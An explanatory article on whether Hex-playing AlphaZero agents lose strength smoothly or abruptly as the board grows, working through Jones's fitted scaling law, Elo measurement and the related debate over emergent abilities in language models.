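# Does the performance of game-playing agents change smoothly or abruptly as problems get larger?

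## What happens to playing strength as a board grows

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game, and how well it plays depends partly on the size of the board. Many games can be played at different sizes under the same rules. People play Go on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 grids, and the connection game Hex works on a board of any width. Researchers can therefore train agents on a range of sizes, starting with boards small enough to solve completely, and plot playing strength against board size. Strength might change gradually as the board grows, or it might drop or jump at a particular size.

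In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) wrote that before his experiments on Hex, it was an open question whether performance would show "spikes" with more compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) or with a larger board. A spike with more compute might indicate that the agent had reached some key insight into the game, while a spike with a larger board might mark a minimum complexity past which there are such insights to discover. His Hex agents showed neither kind of spike. In Nim, however, a game of removing objects from heaps, learning fails once a few heaps are added.

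### Hex

The Danish mathematician and poet Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942, and John Nash rediscovered it some years later. The board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11×11, and each player owns two opposite sides. Players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. The first player to link their two sides with a chain of their own stones wins. A draw is impossible because the only way to stop an opponent from linking their sides is to complete a chain of one's own.

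A Hex board of width n has n² cells, and a game lasts at most n² moves. At every width, the first player can force a win if the game is played without the swap rule, which many players add for fairness. Nash proved this by contradiction. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which contradicts the assumption. The proof does not identify the winning moves, and finding them gets harder with every added row.

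The bridge, a simple Hex pattern, helps illustrate Jones's two readings. Two stones of one colour form a bridge when they do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the owner takes the other, so the stones are effectively connected. An agent that learned this suddenly could stop working out those exchanges move by move, and its strength might jump at that point in training. Larger patterns, such as those that connect a stone to an edge several rows away, need more room than a 3×3 board has, so they would have a minimum board size in Jones's sense. An agent could therefore do better than expected, rather than collapse, once the board has room for a useful pattern.

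### How AlphaZero learns

Jones trained his agents with AlphaZero, a method that Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its basic design dates from the 1950s. Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026) that game programs since then have combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores a position numerically. For decades the search tried every move to avoid missing a hidden threat. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples moves and deliberately leaves some out, and it worked far better than exhaustive search in Go.

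AlphaZero replaces the hand-written evaluation with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a single number that estimates the final result. Researchers call the part that proposes moves the policy network and the part that estimates the result the value network, even when, as here, one network does both.

The network starts with random settings, and the loop then runs as follows. At each turn of a practice game, the program carries out a series of simulated lines of play from the current position. It steers each line towards moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom visited. After enough simulations the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, usually better than the network's first guess, because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program picks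 its move from these improved probabilities, and it plays both sides. When the game ends, the rules supply the result, scored as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term penalizes inaccurate estimates. The second term penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities p and the improved probabilities π from the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The updated network guides the search in the next games, which again yield better training targets.

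In the same year, Anthony, Tian and Barber built a similar loop for Hex (*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, 2017). They describe search as planning for one position at a time, and the network as generalising from those plans to new positions. Their agent learned from scratch and beat MoHex 1.0, an established Hex program.

A larger board makes the task harder for both the search and the network. An empty 5×5 board has 25 possible openings, and an 11×11 board has 121. With 100 simulations, a program can try each opening four times on the small board but cannot try them all on the large one. It therefore has to rely more on the network's proposals, and the network has far more positions to cover. If the number of simulations stays fixed, we should expect playing strength to decline somewhat as the board grows. The dispute is about whether that decline is smooth or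 abrupt.

### Elo ratings and scaling laws

To plot strength one needs a number for it, and the usual choice is the Elo rating, which chess federations also use. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out the formula. If players A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, then A's expected score against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

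$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. A 400-point gap gives A odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%.

Behind the formula stands the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive playing strength. A player of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

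$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A rating r is related to strength a by r = 400 log₁₀ a, and substituting this into the Elo formula gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example, a 200-point difference corresponds to a strength ratio of about 3.16 to 1, which again gives 3.16/4.16, or 76%.

Adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change any predicted result, so ratings have no natural zero. Agents for 5×5 and 9×9 Hex never play each other, so comparing their ratings requires a common anchor, such as each agent's distance from perfect play, meaning play that never gives away a theoretically won position. The rating scale also requires strength to be transitive, a limitation Jones acknowledges. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, giving each agent a single rating cannot describe all three results.

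A scaling law is a regular relation between performance and the resources that go into training. Most are power laws, in which each doubling of the resource multiplies performance by the same factor. In the best-known example, Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the prediction error of language models falls as a power of model size, data and compute, provided that neither of the other two is the bottleneck. Neumann and Gros point out that because Elo is a logarithm, a power law in playing strength appears as a straight line when one plots Elo against the logarithm of the resource. If strength grows as the square root of compute, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute makes an agent ten times as strong, which is 400 Elo points, and each tenfold increase adds 200. The line has to flatten somewhere because no agent can improve on perfect play, and on a small board it may flatten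 early.

Such laws let researchers use a series of experiments that need little compute to forecast the result of one that needs much more. Jones's contribution was to try this with problem size as well as model size.

### How fast the games get harder

Each Hex cell is empty or holds a stone of either colour, so a board of width n has at most 3 to the power n² arrangements. Going from width 8 to width 9 adds 17 cells and multiplies that maximum by about 129 million. Fewer positions are legal, because the players alternate, but the standard 11×11 board still has about 10⁵⁶ of them.

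A program can solve a game without examining every position, because it needs only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. In *Expected Work Search*, Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024) measured how many positions their solver examined before it could prove who wins from the empty Hex board. They ran it first with very little knowledge of the game, then with rules for recognising safe connections, such as the bridge, and excluding pointless moves.

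| Board | Ceiling on arrangements | Positions searched, little Hex knowledge | Positions searched, with Hex knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 283 | not reported |
| 5×5 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 37,034 | not reported |
| 6×6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 93,963,192 | 26 |
| 7×7 | 2.4 × 10²³ | not reported | 2,318 |
| 8×8 | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | not reported | 555,158 |

Both columns of search counts climb quickly. Without knowledge, the count grows by a factor of about 2,500 from 5×5 to 6×6. But a modest amount of knowledge cut the 6×6 search from 94 million positions to 26. Solving the 10×10 board took an earlier team 63 days of parallel computation, with more refined Hex knowledge than this solver had. The savings also tend to rise with board size. *A Reverse Hex Solver* (2017), which covers a variant where the player who connects loses, reports that four features that saved nothing on 5×5 boards all shortened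 the search on 6×6.

Complexity theorists consider a game on boards of every size and ask how hard it is to decide, for an arbitrary position, whether the player to move can force a win. Bläser and Czerner (2026) recall in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that this problem is PSPACE-complete for Hex. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can decide using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. "Complete" means that the Hex problem is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for all Hex positions would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most theorists think no such method exists.

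Go is harder still under Japanese rules, where the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any method that determines the winner from every position must take exponential time on some of them. The added difficulty comes from captures, which can empty the board and let it refill, so a game can last exponentially long. Hex stones are never removed, so the game soon runs out of cells. Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position, and the problem's exact complexity class under them is unknown. Bläser and Czerner settled only a version whose input also includes a compact description of the game so far, which they proved complete for exponential space.

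These theorems do not determine how a learned agent's strength will change as the board grows. They concern the worst positions that anyone can construct, and according to the chess paper, players probably could not reach its positions from a reasonable start. The theorems also describe growth without limit, and because an exponential curve is smooth, they give no size at which play becomes hard. They are about deciding every position correctly, whereas an agent can raise its Elo rating by making fewer mistakes than its opponent. A game can also be easy in theory yet hard to learn. Nim has a short formula for perfect play, but agents that learn by self-play still miss it.

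### Three questions about larger boards

Researchers test the effect of larger boards in three ways that are easy to confuse. In one, Jones trained a new agent for each board size and tested it on that same size, so a decline in playing strength reflects how much more training the larger game needs.

Another experiment, called size transfer, tests how well an agent trained on small boards plays on larger ones without full retraining. If a network trained only on 5×5 Hex, its training included no positions where the two sides lie nine cells apart. It may play badly on 9×9 even if a fresh agent with the same training budget would learn to play well on that board. A sudden drop in strength could therefore come from the network's design or its training positions, and would not show that 9×9 Hex is abruptly harder.

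In the remaining kind of experiment, researchers give a fixed general model, typically a language model, larger and larger instances of a puzzle without training it for each size. The answer often gets longer as the puzzle grows. The Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs, takes at least 31 moves with five discs and 1,023 with ten. A failure at ten discs may then be due to the difficulty of writing out a thousand moves without a slip. Hex agents don't face this difficulty in the same form because they choose one move at a time. Results from any one of these three kinds of experiment are weak evidence about the other two.

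### Smooth, steep and abrupt

"Smooth", "abrupt" and "steep" have the same meanings in all three settings. Performance changes smoothly if a simple curve fitted to the smaller sizes predicts the larger ones well. It changes abruptly if there is a break, which is a change at some size or compute level that a smooth curve fitted to the smaller values does not predict. "Steep" refers only to how much performance changes per step, so a steep decline can still be smooth. The invented figures below give an agent's Elo rating relative to perfect play, which is set at zero.

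| Board width | Smooth and gentle | Smooth but steep | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 5 | −100 | −250 | −100 |
| 6 | −150 | −450 | −150 |
| 7 | −200 | −650 | −700 |
| 8 | −250 | −850 | −750 |

A straight line through widths 4 to 6 exactly predicts the remaining ratings in the gentle and steep columns. In the abrupt column, the line predicts −200 at width 7, but the agent's rating is −700. Against a perfect opponent, those ratings correspond to expected scores of 24% and less than 2%. The steep agent loses 800 points in total and the abrupt agent loses 700, so the size of the fall does not show whether the decline was abrupt. The gentle and abrupt agents have identical ratings up to width 6, so a researcher who stopped testing there could not tell them apart.

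## Predicting strength from board size and compute in Hex

Jones looked for a single formula that gives a Hex agent's rating from the width of its board and the compute used to train it. The formula has five parameters and covers every board from 3×3 to 9×9.

### The training runs

The data come from about 200 AlphaZero training runs, each on a single board size. Jones varied compute by changing the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer and the length of the run. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Most other settings were the same in every run, including the search, which built a tree of 64 positions (nodes) before each move.

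These networks are very small. ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, uses about 20 million parameters, while Jones found that 500,000 are enough for perfect play on 9×9 Hex. Go programs usually use convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors all over the board, but the Hex networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. A fully connected network doesn't automatically apply what it learns about a bridge in one corner to a bridge in another, and a larger board has more places in which it must learn each pattern. A convolutional network might therefore follow a different law.

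Jones used preliminary runs to set the maximum network size and compute for each board size. He measured compute in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a processor performs.

| Board | Largest network | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 layers of 2 neurons | 10¹² |
| 4×4 | 4 layers of 16 | 10¹³ |
| 5×5 | 8 layers of 16 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 6×6 | 8 layers of 128 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
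| 7×7 | 8 layers of 512 | 10¹⁶ |
| 8×8 | 8 layers of 512 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 9×9 | 8 layers of 1,024 | 10¹⁷ |

Larger networks would probably not have helped much on the small boards, where the networks Jones allowed already reach perfect play with less compute per game. Still, the results depend to some extent on limits that Jones set before the main experiment.

During each run he saved snapshots of the agent at points evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute. A run that reached its compute limit produced 21 snapshots, and all the runs together produced 2,800. Training took about 500 hours of processing on consumer graphics cards. The fastest agent on the 9×9 board came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in about three hours on one card.

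### From matches to ratings

To rate the snapshots, Jones had each one play every other snapshot for its board size 1,024 times, roughly 700 million games in total. Each agent moved first in half of its games against a given opponent. This matters because he left out the swap rule, so the first player can always win with perfect play. Two perfect players would each win only the games in which they moved first, and so score 50%.

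The matches give only relative ratings, so Jones used MoHex, a conventional Hex program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as a fixed zero. His best agents scored about evenly against it over 128 games. An even score over that many games has a sampling margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, or 50 Elo points, so the zero is known only to about that accuracy. The experiment stops at 9×9 because Jones would have had no perfect opponent to measure against on the standard 11×11 board.

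An Elo rating depends only on who wins. Lovering, Forde and colleagues reused these Hex agents in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* and showed that AlphaZero often wastes moves. A player in a winning position can waste a move without lowering its Elo, as long as the position is still winning afterwards. A smooth rating curve is therefore evidence that results change smoothly, but what the network has learned about the game could develop less evenly.

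### The fitted law

An agent's rating follows a rough S-shape during a single training run, staying near random play at first, then climbing and leveling off. A small network levels off early, while a large one uses more compute per game but can reach a higher rating. Jones therefore worked with the compute frontier, which is the best rating that any snapshot reached at each level of compute on a given board. A jump in one run affects the frontier only if that run overtakes all the others, so the frontier is a better test of whether the best achievable rating changes abruptly with compute than of whether individual agents learn in sudden steps.

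Each frontier has a flat stretch at the bottom, a climb, and another flat stretch at zero, where play is perfect. For a board of width n and training compute C, Jones fitted

$$\text{plateau} = -270n + 570$$

$$\text{incline} = -430n + 510\log_{10} C - 4400$$

$$\text{Elo} = \min(0,\ \max(\text{plateau},\ \text{incline}))$$

The plateau is the rating of random play, which an agent doesn't exceed until it has had enough training. The incline is the agent's rating while it is improving. The last line takes the higher of the two and caps it at zero.

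Setting the incline to zero with n = 9 gives the compute needed for perfect play on a 9×9 board. The equation becomes 510 log₁₀ C = 4400 + 3870, so log₁₀ C is about 16.2 and C is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Each additional row raises log₁₀ C by 430/510, or 0.843, which multiplies the compute by about seven. Setting the incline equal to the plateau gives the compute at which learning starts.

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which learning starts | Compute for perfect play |
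|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 4×4 | −510 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| 6×6 | −1,050 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.9 × 10¹³ |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 8.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8×8 | −1,590 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

On every board, the training limit was at least four times the compute needed for perfect play according to the formula. The data therefore cover the full rise in performance at each size, and the upper end of the 9×9 curve was measured rather than predicted.

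The compute required increases sevenfold with each added row, which is steep, but the number of possible positions grows much faster. The agents evidently learn things about Hex that apply to many positions.

### Strength at a fixed budget

The formula also predicts how strength varies with board size when every size gets the same training compute. With a budget of 10¹³ operations, agents reach perfect play on boards up to 5×5. On larger boards, their predicted Elo is −350 at width 6, −780 at width 7, −1,210 at width 8 and −1,640 at width 9. Against a perfect opponent, the 6×6 agent would have an expected score of about 12%, and the 7×7 agent about 1%.

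At this budget, the ratings for widths 3 to 5 are all zero, meaning perfect play. Someone who had only those ratings might well predict zero at width 6 too, and the fall there would look like a break. Perfect scores at one budget don't show how much compute was to spare. Jones could anticipate the fall because he also had ratings for small-board agents at lower budgets, where they were still short of perfect play.

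An agent with a fixed training budget loses 430 points per row relative to perfect play. Well over half of that loss arises because the gap between random and perfect play widens by 270 points with each row, which Jones points out is a property of the game and not of any agent. Relative to random play, the agent loses only 160 points per row.

In the range where performance rises with compute, ten times as much compute adds 510 Elo points at any given board size. Doubling compute adds about 154 points, which gives an expected score of 71% against the agent with less compute. Jones rounds this to two-thirds, which is also the result in a simple model where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. An exact two-thirds would require playing strength, in Bradley-Terry terms, to be proportional to compute. The fit is somewhat steeper, with strength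 growing as compute to the power 510/400, or about 1.3.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the coefficient relating Elo to compute in these experiments as constant across board sizes. This describes the fitted law accurately, but the formula has only one compute coefficient, so the fit could not have produced a different slope for each board. The evidence for a common slope is that the seven frontiers lie close to the fitted curves. Jones does not report a fit with a separate slope for each board, and a gradual drift in the slope would be harder to notice than a sudden change.

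### Two figures that disagree with the fit

In the text, Jones summarises the law with four rounded figures, only two of which agree with his fitted parameters. The last column of the table below comes from a second fit, to ratings he obtained from games against a single strong opponent.

| Quantity | Stated in the text | Implied by the main fit | Implied by the single-opponent fit |
|---|---|---|---|
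| Elo gained per tenfold compute | 500 | 510 | 600 |
| Rise in compute for perfect play, per row | 7-fold | 7.0-fold | 9.6-fold |
| Rise in compute at which learning starts, per row | 4-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Growth in the gap between random and perfect play, per row | 500 Elo | 270 Elo | 330 Elo |

The four stated figures cannot all be right, because any three of them determine the fourth. If the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each added row and the compute at which learning starts rises fourfold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 7/4, or 0.24 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, each row adds about 120 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play, not the stated 500.

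For anyone using the law, the fitted parameters are a better guide than the summary. They are consistent with one another, and they put random play on the 9×9 board at −1,860, close to the 2,000-point gap that Jones gives elsewhere in the paper. A gap that grew by 500 points per row would add 3,000 points between 3×3 and 9×9 alone. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that strength changes smoothly.

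### Forecasting larger boards from smaller ones

Jones tested whether the law could predict results on larger boards than those used to fit it, because a formula fitted to all seven boards at once could describe them well and still fail at prediction. He fitted the law to the boards up to some maximum size, predicted the frontiers of the larger boards, and compared those predictions with the measured frontiers. He then added the next board to the fit and repeated the comparison.

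Such a test needs at least two board sizes, because results from a single size can't show how the rating depends on width. Extrapolating from two means assuming that the same change continues with each added row, and a third size is needed to check this. According to the formula, perfect play on 9×9 takes about 340 times as much compute as on 6×6, so an accurate forecast from the smaller boards saves a lot of training.

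Jones reports that the forecast error was small from the start and fell exponentially as he added boards to the fit. If performance had changed abruptly at 7×7, for example, the laws fitted to boards up to 6×6 should have failed on every larger board, but they did not. This is the paper's strongest evidence that strength changes smoothly with board size, stronger than the closeness of the overall fit.

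The forecasting test has some weaknesses. Jones measured the error as residual variance, the variation in the actual frontier that the forecast leaves unexplained, and did not convert it into Elo points, so it is hard to say how far wrong a particular forecast was. Adding boards to the fit also narrows the gap in size to the board being forecast, so part of the improvement may come from easier forecasts rather than from more data. Jones held back the data for the larger boards when setting the law's five parameters, but he appears to have chosen the form of the law after looking at the frontiers for all the boards.

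*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more recent test in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Scaling laws fitted to training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations predicted the Elo ratings of agents trained with 10¹⁸ operations, with errors in win rate of about 6% in both games. Elo was also significantly easier to extrapolate than the average score per episode, which supports Jones's choice of measure. But the test extrapolated only to more training compute in the same games, so it provides no evidence about larger problems.

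Jones tested seven board sizes of one game. He suggests that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, and he wanted to see the experiment repeated in other games. The formula predicts that perfect play on the standard 11×11 board would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and it could be extended to 19×19, but he did not test any forecast beyond width 9.

### Other curves and another way to rate the agents

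The fitted law, which Jones calls a change-point model, has sharp corners where the climb begins and ends. He chose this form because its parameters are easy to interpret, not because he found sudden changes in the data. He first tried straight lines, but the flat stretches at either end of each frontier distorted the estimated slopes. He then tried smooth S-shaped curves, which fitted much better but had parameters that were hard to interpret. The change-point model had the same average squared error as the S-shaped curves, so a curve without corners describes the agents equally well.

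Elo ratings assume that strength is transitive. Jones worried that the pattern might have come from violations of this assumption, combined with the different numbers of agents on different boards. To check, he had every snapshot play about 64,000 games against one top-rated agent, which gave ratings that do not depend on transitivity.

However, many of these games were very uneven. Under the Elo formula, a random player rated 2,000 points below its opponent would win about one game in 100,000. (Jones puts it at one in a million, which would correspond to a gap of 2,400 points.) Over 64,000 games, such a player would usually win once or not at all, so the ratings of the weakest agents are very uncertain.

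The new frontiers were noisier but had the same shape, and Jones concluded that non-transitivity had not produced them. That seems right for the shape, but the coefficients are less certain. The single-opponent fit gives 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations for perfect play on a 9×9 board, about three times the main estimate. The two fits also differ in how fast this requirement grows with board size, so the gap would widen to a factor of about 5.6 on an 11×11 board. Both laws are smooth, but a researcher planning a larger experiment would get quite different compute estimates from them.

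A bug in Jones's code is another reason for caution about the exact numbers. AlphaZero's search has a setting that controls how much weight it gives to the network's proposals relative to what it finds by looking ahead. The best value in Jones's experiments was about 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work, and in the paper he was unsure why. He later disclosed that his code miscalculated a constant called lambda. He attributes the unusual value to this bug and thinks it likely affects the published results, but he left it in place so that the code would still reproduce them. The agents competed on equal terms because the same code trained them all. But a corrected program could give a different law, and it is unclear whether the correction would affect every board equally.

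### Trading training for search

An agent also uses compute when it plays. In the experiments so far, every agent searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in the rating matches. Jones also took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes per move without training them further. Larger searches made them substantially stronger, and each agent's rating again followed an S-shaped curve.

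*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) separately analyzes one of these agents, which had two layers of 128 neurons. It fits a curve made of several power laws joined by smooth bends, and the curve accurately extrapolated the agent's rating to search sizes not used in the fit. The "breaks" in the title are these bends in the fitted curve, not unpredicted changes in performance. Only the amount of search during play varied, because training always used 64 nodes.

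Jones then looked for combinations of training and search that give the same rating. He found that ten times as much training compute makes up for about fifteen times less search compute. The relation he fitted for the 9×9 board is

$$\log_{10}(\text{search}) = -1.2\log_{10}(\text{training}) + 0.004\,\text{Elo} + 29$$

An agent trained with 10¹⁵ operations needs about 10⁸ operations of search to reach a rating of −750. With 10¹⁶ operations of training, it needs only about 6 × 10⁶. More training can replace search until the search is down to one node, at which point the agent no longer looks ahead. For a network of fixed size that starts with a 64-node search, about 30 times as much training would be enough to get there.

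Jones was surprised that search could replace training so readily, given how little compute a search needs by comparison. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across every position that might arise. Whether more training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how often the agent will play, because training is done once and search is repeated at every move.

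If search compute stays constant, the fitted relation implies that ten times as much training adds about 300 Elo points, well short of the 510 in the main law. This is probably because the rating matches fixed the number of nodes rather than the compute per move. Larger networks need more operations per node, so agents higher up the frontier tended to use more compute during play as well as in training. Some of the 510 points may therefore come from the extra compute during play.

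The fixed search of 64 nodes also matters for board size, because it covers a smaller share of the possible moves on a larger board. A search that grew with the board might reduce the 430-point loss per row. At the rate Jones measured on 9×9 boards, recovering 430 points would take about 50 times as much search compute. Jones did not measure this rate on any other board size, so it could be quite different on smaller boards.

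## Telling a real break from a steep but smooth decline

The fitted Hex law describes a smooth decline, with no break at any board size. If numbers computed from it look like a collapse, the cause must be the choice of performance measure or the way compute is allocated.

### A collapse made from a smooth law

Suppose a researcher trains one agent for each board from 3×3 to 9×9, spends the same compute on each, and has them all play a perfect opponent, moving first in half the games. The law that Jones fitted predicts these results for two budgets:

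| Board | Elo at 10¹⁴ operations | Expected score | Elo at 10¹² operations | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4×4 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 5×5 | 0 | 50% | −430 | 7.8% |
| 6×6 | 0 | 50% | −860 | 0.7% |
| 7×7 | −270 | 17% | −1,290 | 0.06% |
| 8×8 | −700 | 1.8% | −1,590 | 0.01% |
| 9×9 | −1,130 | 0.15% | −1,860 | 0.002% |

With the larger budget, the agents score 50% on four boards in a row, then 17%, 1.8% and 0.15% on the next three. Anyone who saw only those scores would probably conclude that something goes badly wrong at 7×7.

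The budget determines where the decline starts. A budget of 10¹⁴ is twice what perfect play needs on 6×6 and less than a third of what it needs on 7×7, but the surplus on small boards doesn't raise the rating because ratings can't exceed zero. Without that ceiling, the line that gives −270 at width 7 would give +160 at width 6 and +590 at width 5, and each one-step increase in width would lower the rating by the same 430 points.

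This corner appears in both expected scores and Elo, since both have the ceiling, but it moves when the budget changes. It falls between 4×4 and 5×5 with 10¹² operations, between 6×6 and 7×7 with 10¹⁴, and between 8×8 and 9×9 with 10¹⁶. Because the drop moves up one row each time the budget grows sevenfold, it is a product of the budget. A drop that stayed at 7×7 whatever the budget would be evidence of something special about 7×7 Hex.

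The choice of measure affects how the decline looks once it has started. Elo falls by 430 points with each increase in board size after 7×7. The expected score falls by 33 percentage points from 6×6 to 7×7, by 16 from 7×7 to 8×8 and by less than 2 from 8×8 to 9×9, so the decline seems almost over by 9×9 even though Elo is still falling as fast as before. Converting the scores to odds shows the regular pattern again. The odds against the agent are about 4.7 to 1 on 7×7, 56 to 1 on 8×8 and 670 to 1 on 9×9, increasing by a factor of about 12 each time.

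A short match makes the collapse look more complete than it is. In a 128-game match, the length Jones used against MoHex, the 8×8 agent in the table would win about two games, and the 9×9 agent would have an 83% chance of winning none. The 9×9 agent would usually score the same as a random player, although it is 730 Elo points stronger.

With the smaller budget of 10¹² operations, agents also reach a floor at 8×8, where they play at random because learning on that board starts at about 1.8 × 10¹² operations. On larger boards, their rating falls by 270 points per row, as the rating of random play does. Measured relative to random play, their strength is 240 points on 3×3, 510 on 4×4, 350 on 5×5, 190 on 6×6, 30 on 7×7 and zero on 8×8. It rises at first because perfect play on 3×3 is only 240 points above random play. Ten times as much compute would put the agent 380 points above random play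 on 8×8.

The expected score is a continuous function of the Elo difference, and a change of one Elo point never moves it by more than 0.15 percentage points. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that under a continuous measure, small enough steps in the underlying quantity always give small steps in the score, whereas a measure with a pass mark jumps at the mark however small the steps are. In Hex, the steps can't be made arbitrarily small because boards grow by whole rows. A researcher can always add another compute level between two others, but there is no square board between 6×6 and 7×7, and a single step of 430 points can take an expected score from 78% to 22%.

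Win rate is still a useful measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) contrast it with Bradley-Terry strength, which may have no upper limit in a game whose perfect strategy nobody knows. Two agents rated 400 and 800 points above a common opponent score 91% and 99% against it, even though the stronger agent beats the weaker one at odds of 10 to 1. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what people want from the agent. They note that a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion at chess, so further gains in engine strength don't change that result. Similarly, at a budget of 10¹⁴, an agent really has lost most of its value to someone who needs it to win on 7×7 boards. But that person could have predicted the loss by forecasting the agent's Elo rating and converting it to a win rate.

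### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued over the same problem in language models, where model size or training compute varies and the tasks stay fixed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

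Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute many of these jumps to the scoring. Suppose the probability p that a model gets one token right (here, one digit of the answer) rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, its expected score is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

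If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and errors are independent, then as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on the whole answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Errors are not in fact independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but when they scored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. They tested only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so any rise between those two sizes would have looked sudden.

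Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. They also deliberately produced a jump of their own. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

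Chance could also explain some of the claims. The paper counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families. (It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to about 88,000.) With so many curves, a few are likely to look abrupt by chance.

Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found the probability models gave to the correct answers improved even at model sizes where accuracy stayed flat. They thought scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold.

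Their argument applies closely to Hex. An agent that moves first starts in a theoretically won position, and a perfect opponent never gives back a win. The agent therefore wins only if every move it makes preserves the win, so a victory over a perfect opponent is an all-or-nothing score like exact string match. The agent can't win when it moves second, so the 17% in the table means that it plays about 35% of its games as first player without a losing mistake. The equivalent of counting wrong digits would be the share of solved positions in which the agent picks a winning move.

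### Jumps that remain under other measures

Several later papers report sudden changes that persist when performance is measured differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that the published jumps "evaporate", and cites modular arithmetic and translation from the International Phonetic Alphabet as tasks where performance is still discontinuous. It also questions the numerical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence. According to the survey, this test requires the total change in performance to be 100 times the median change between neighbouring models. A curve could be quite abrupt and still fail that test.

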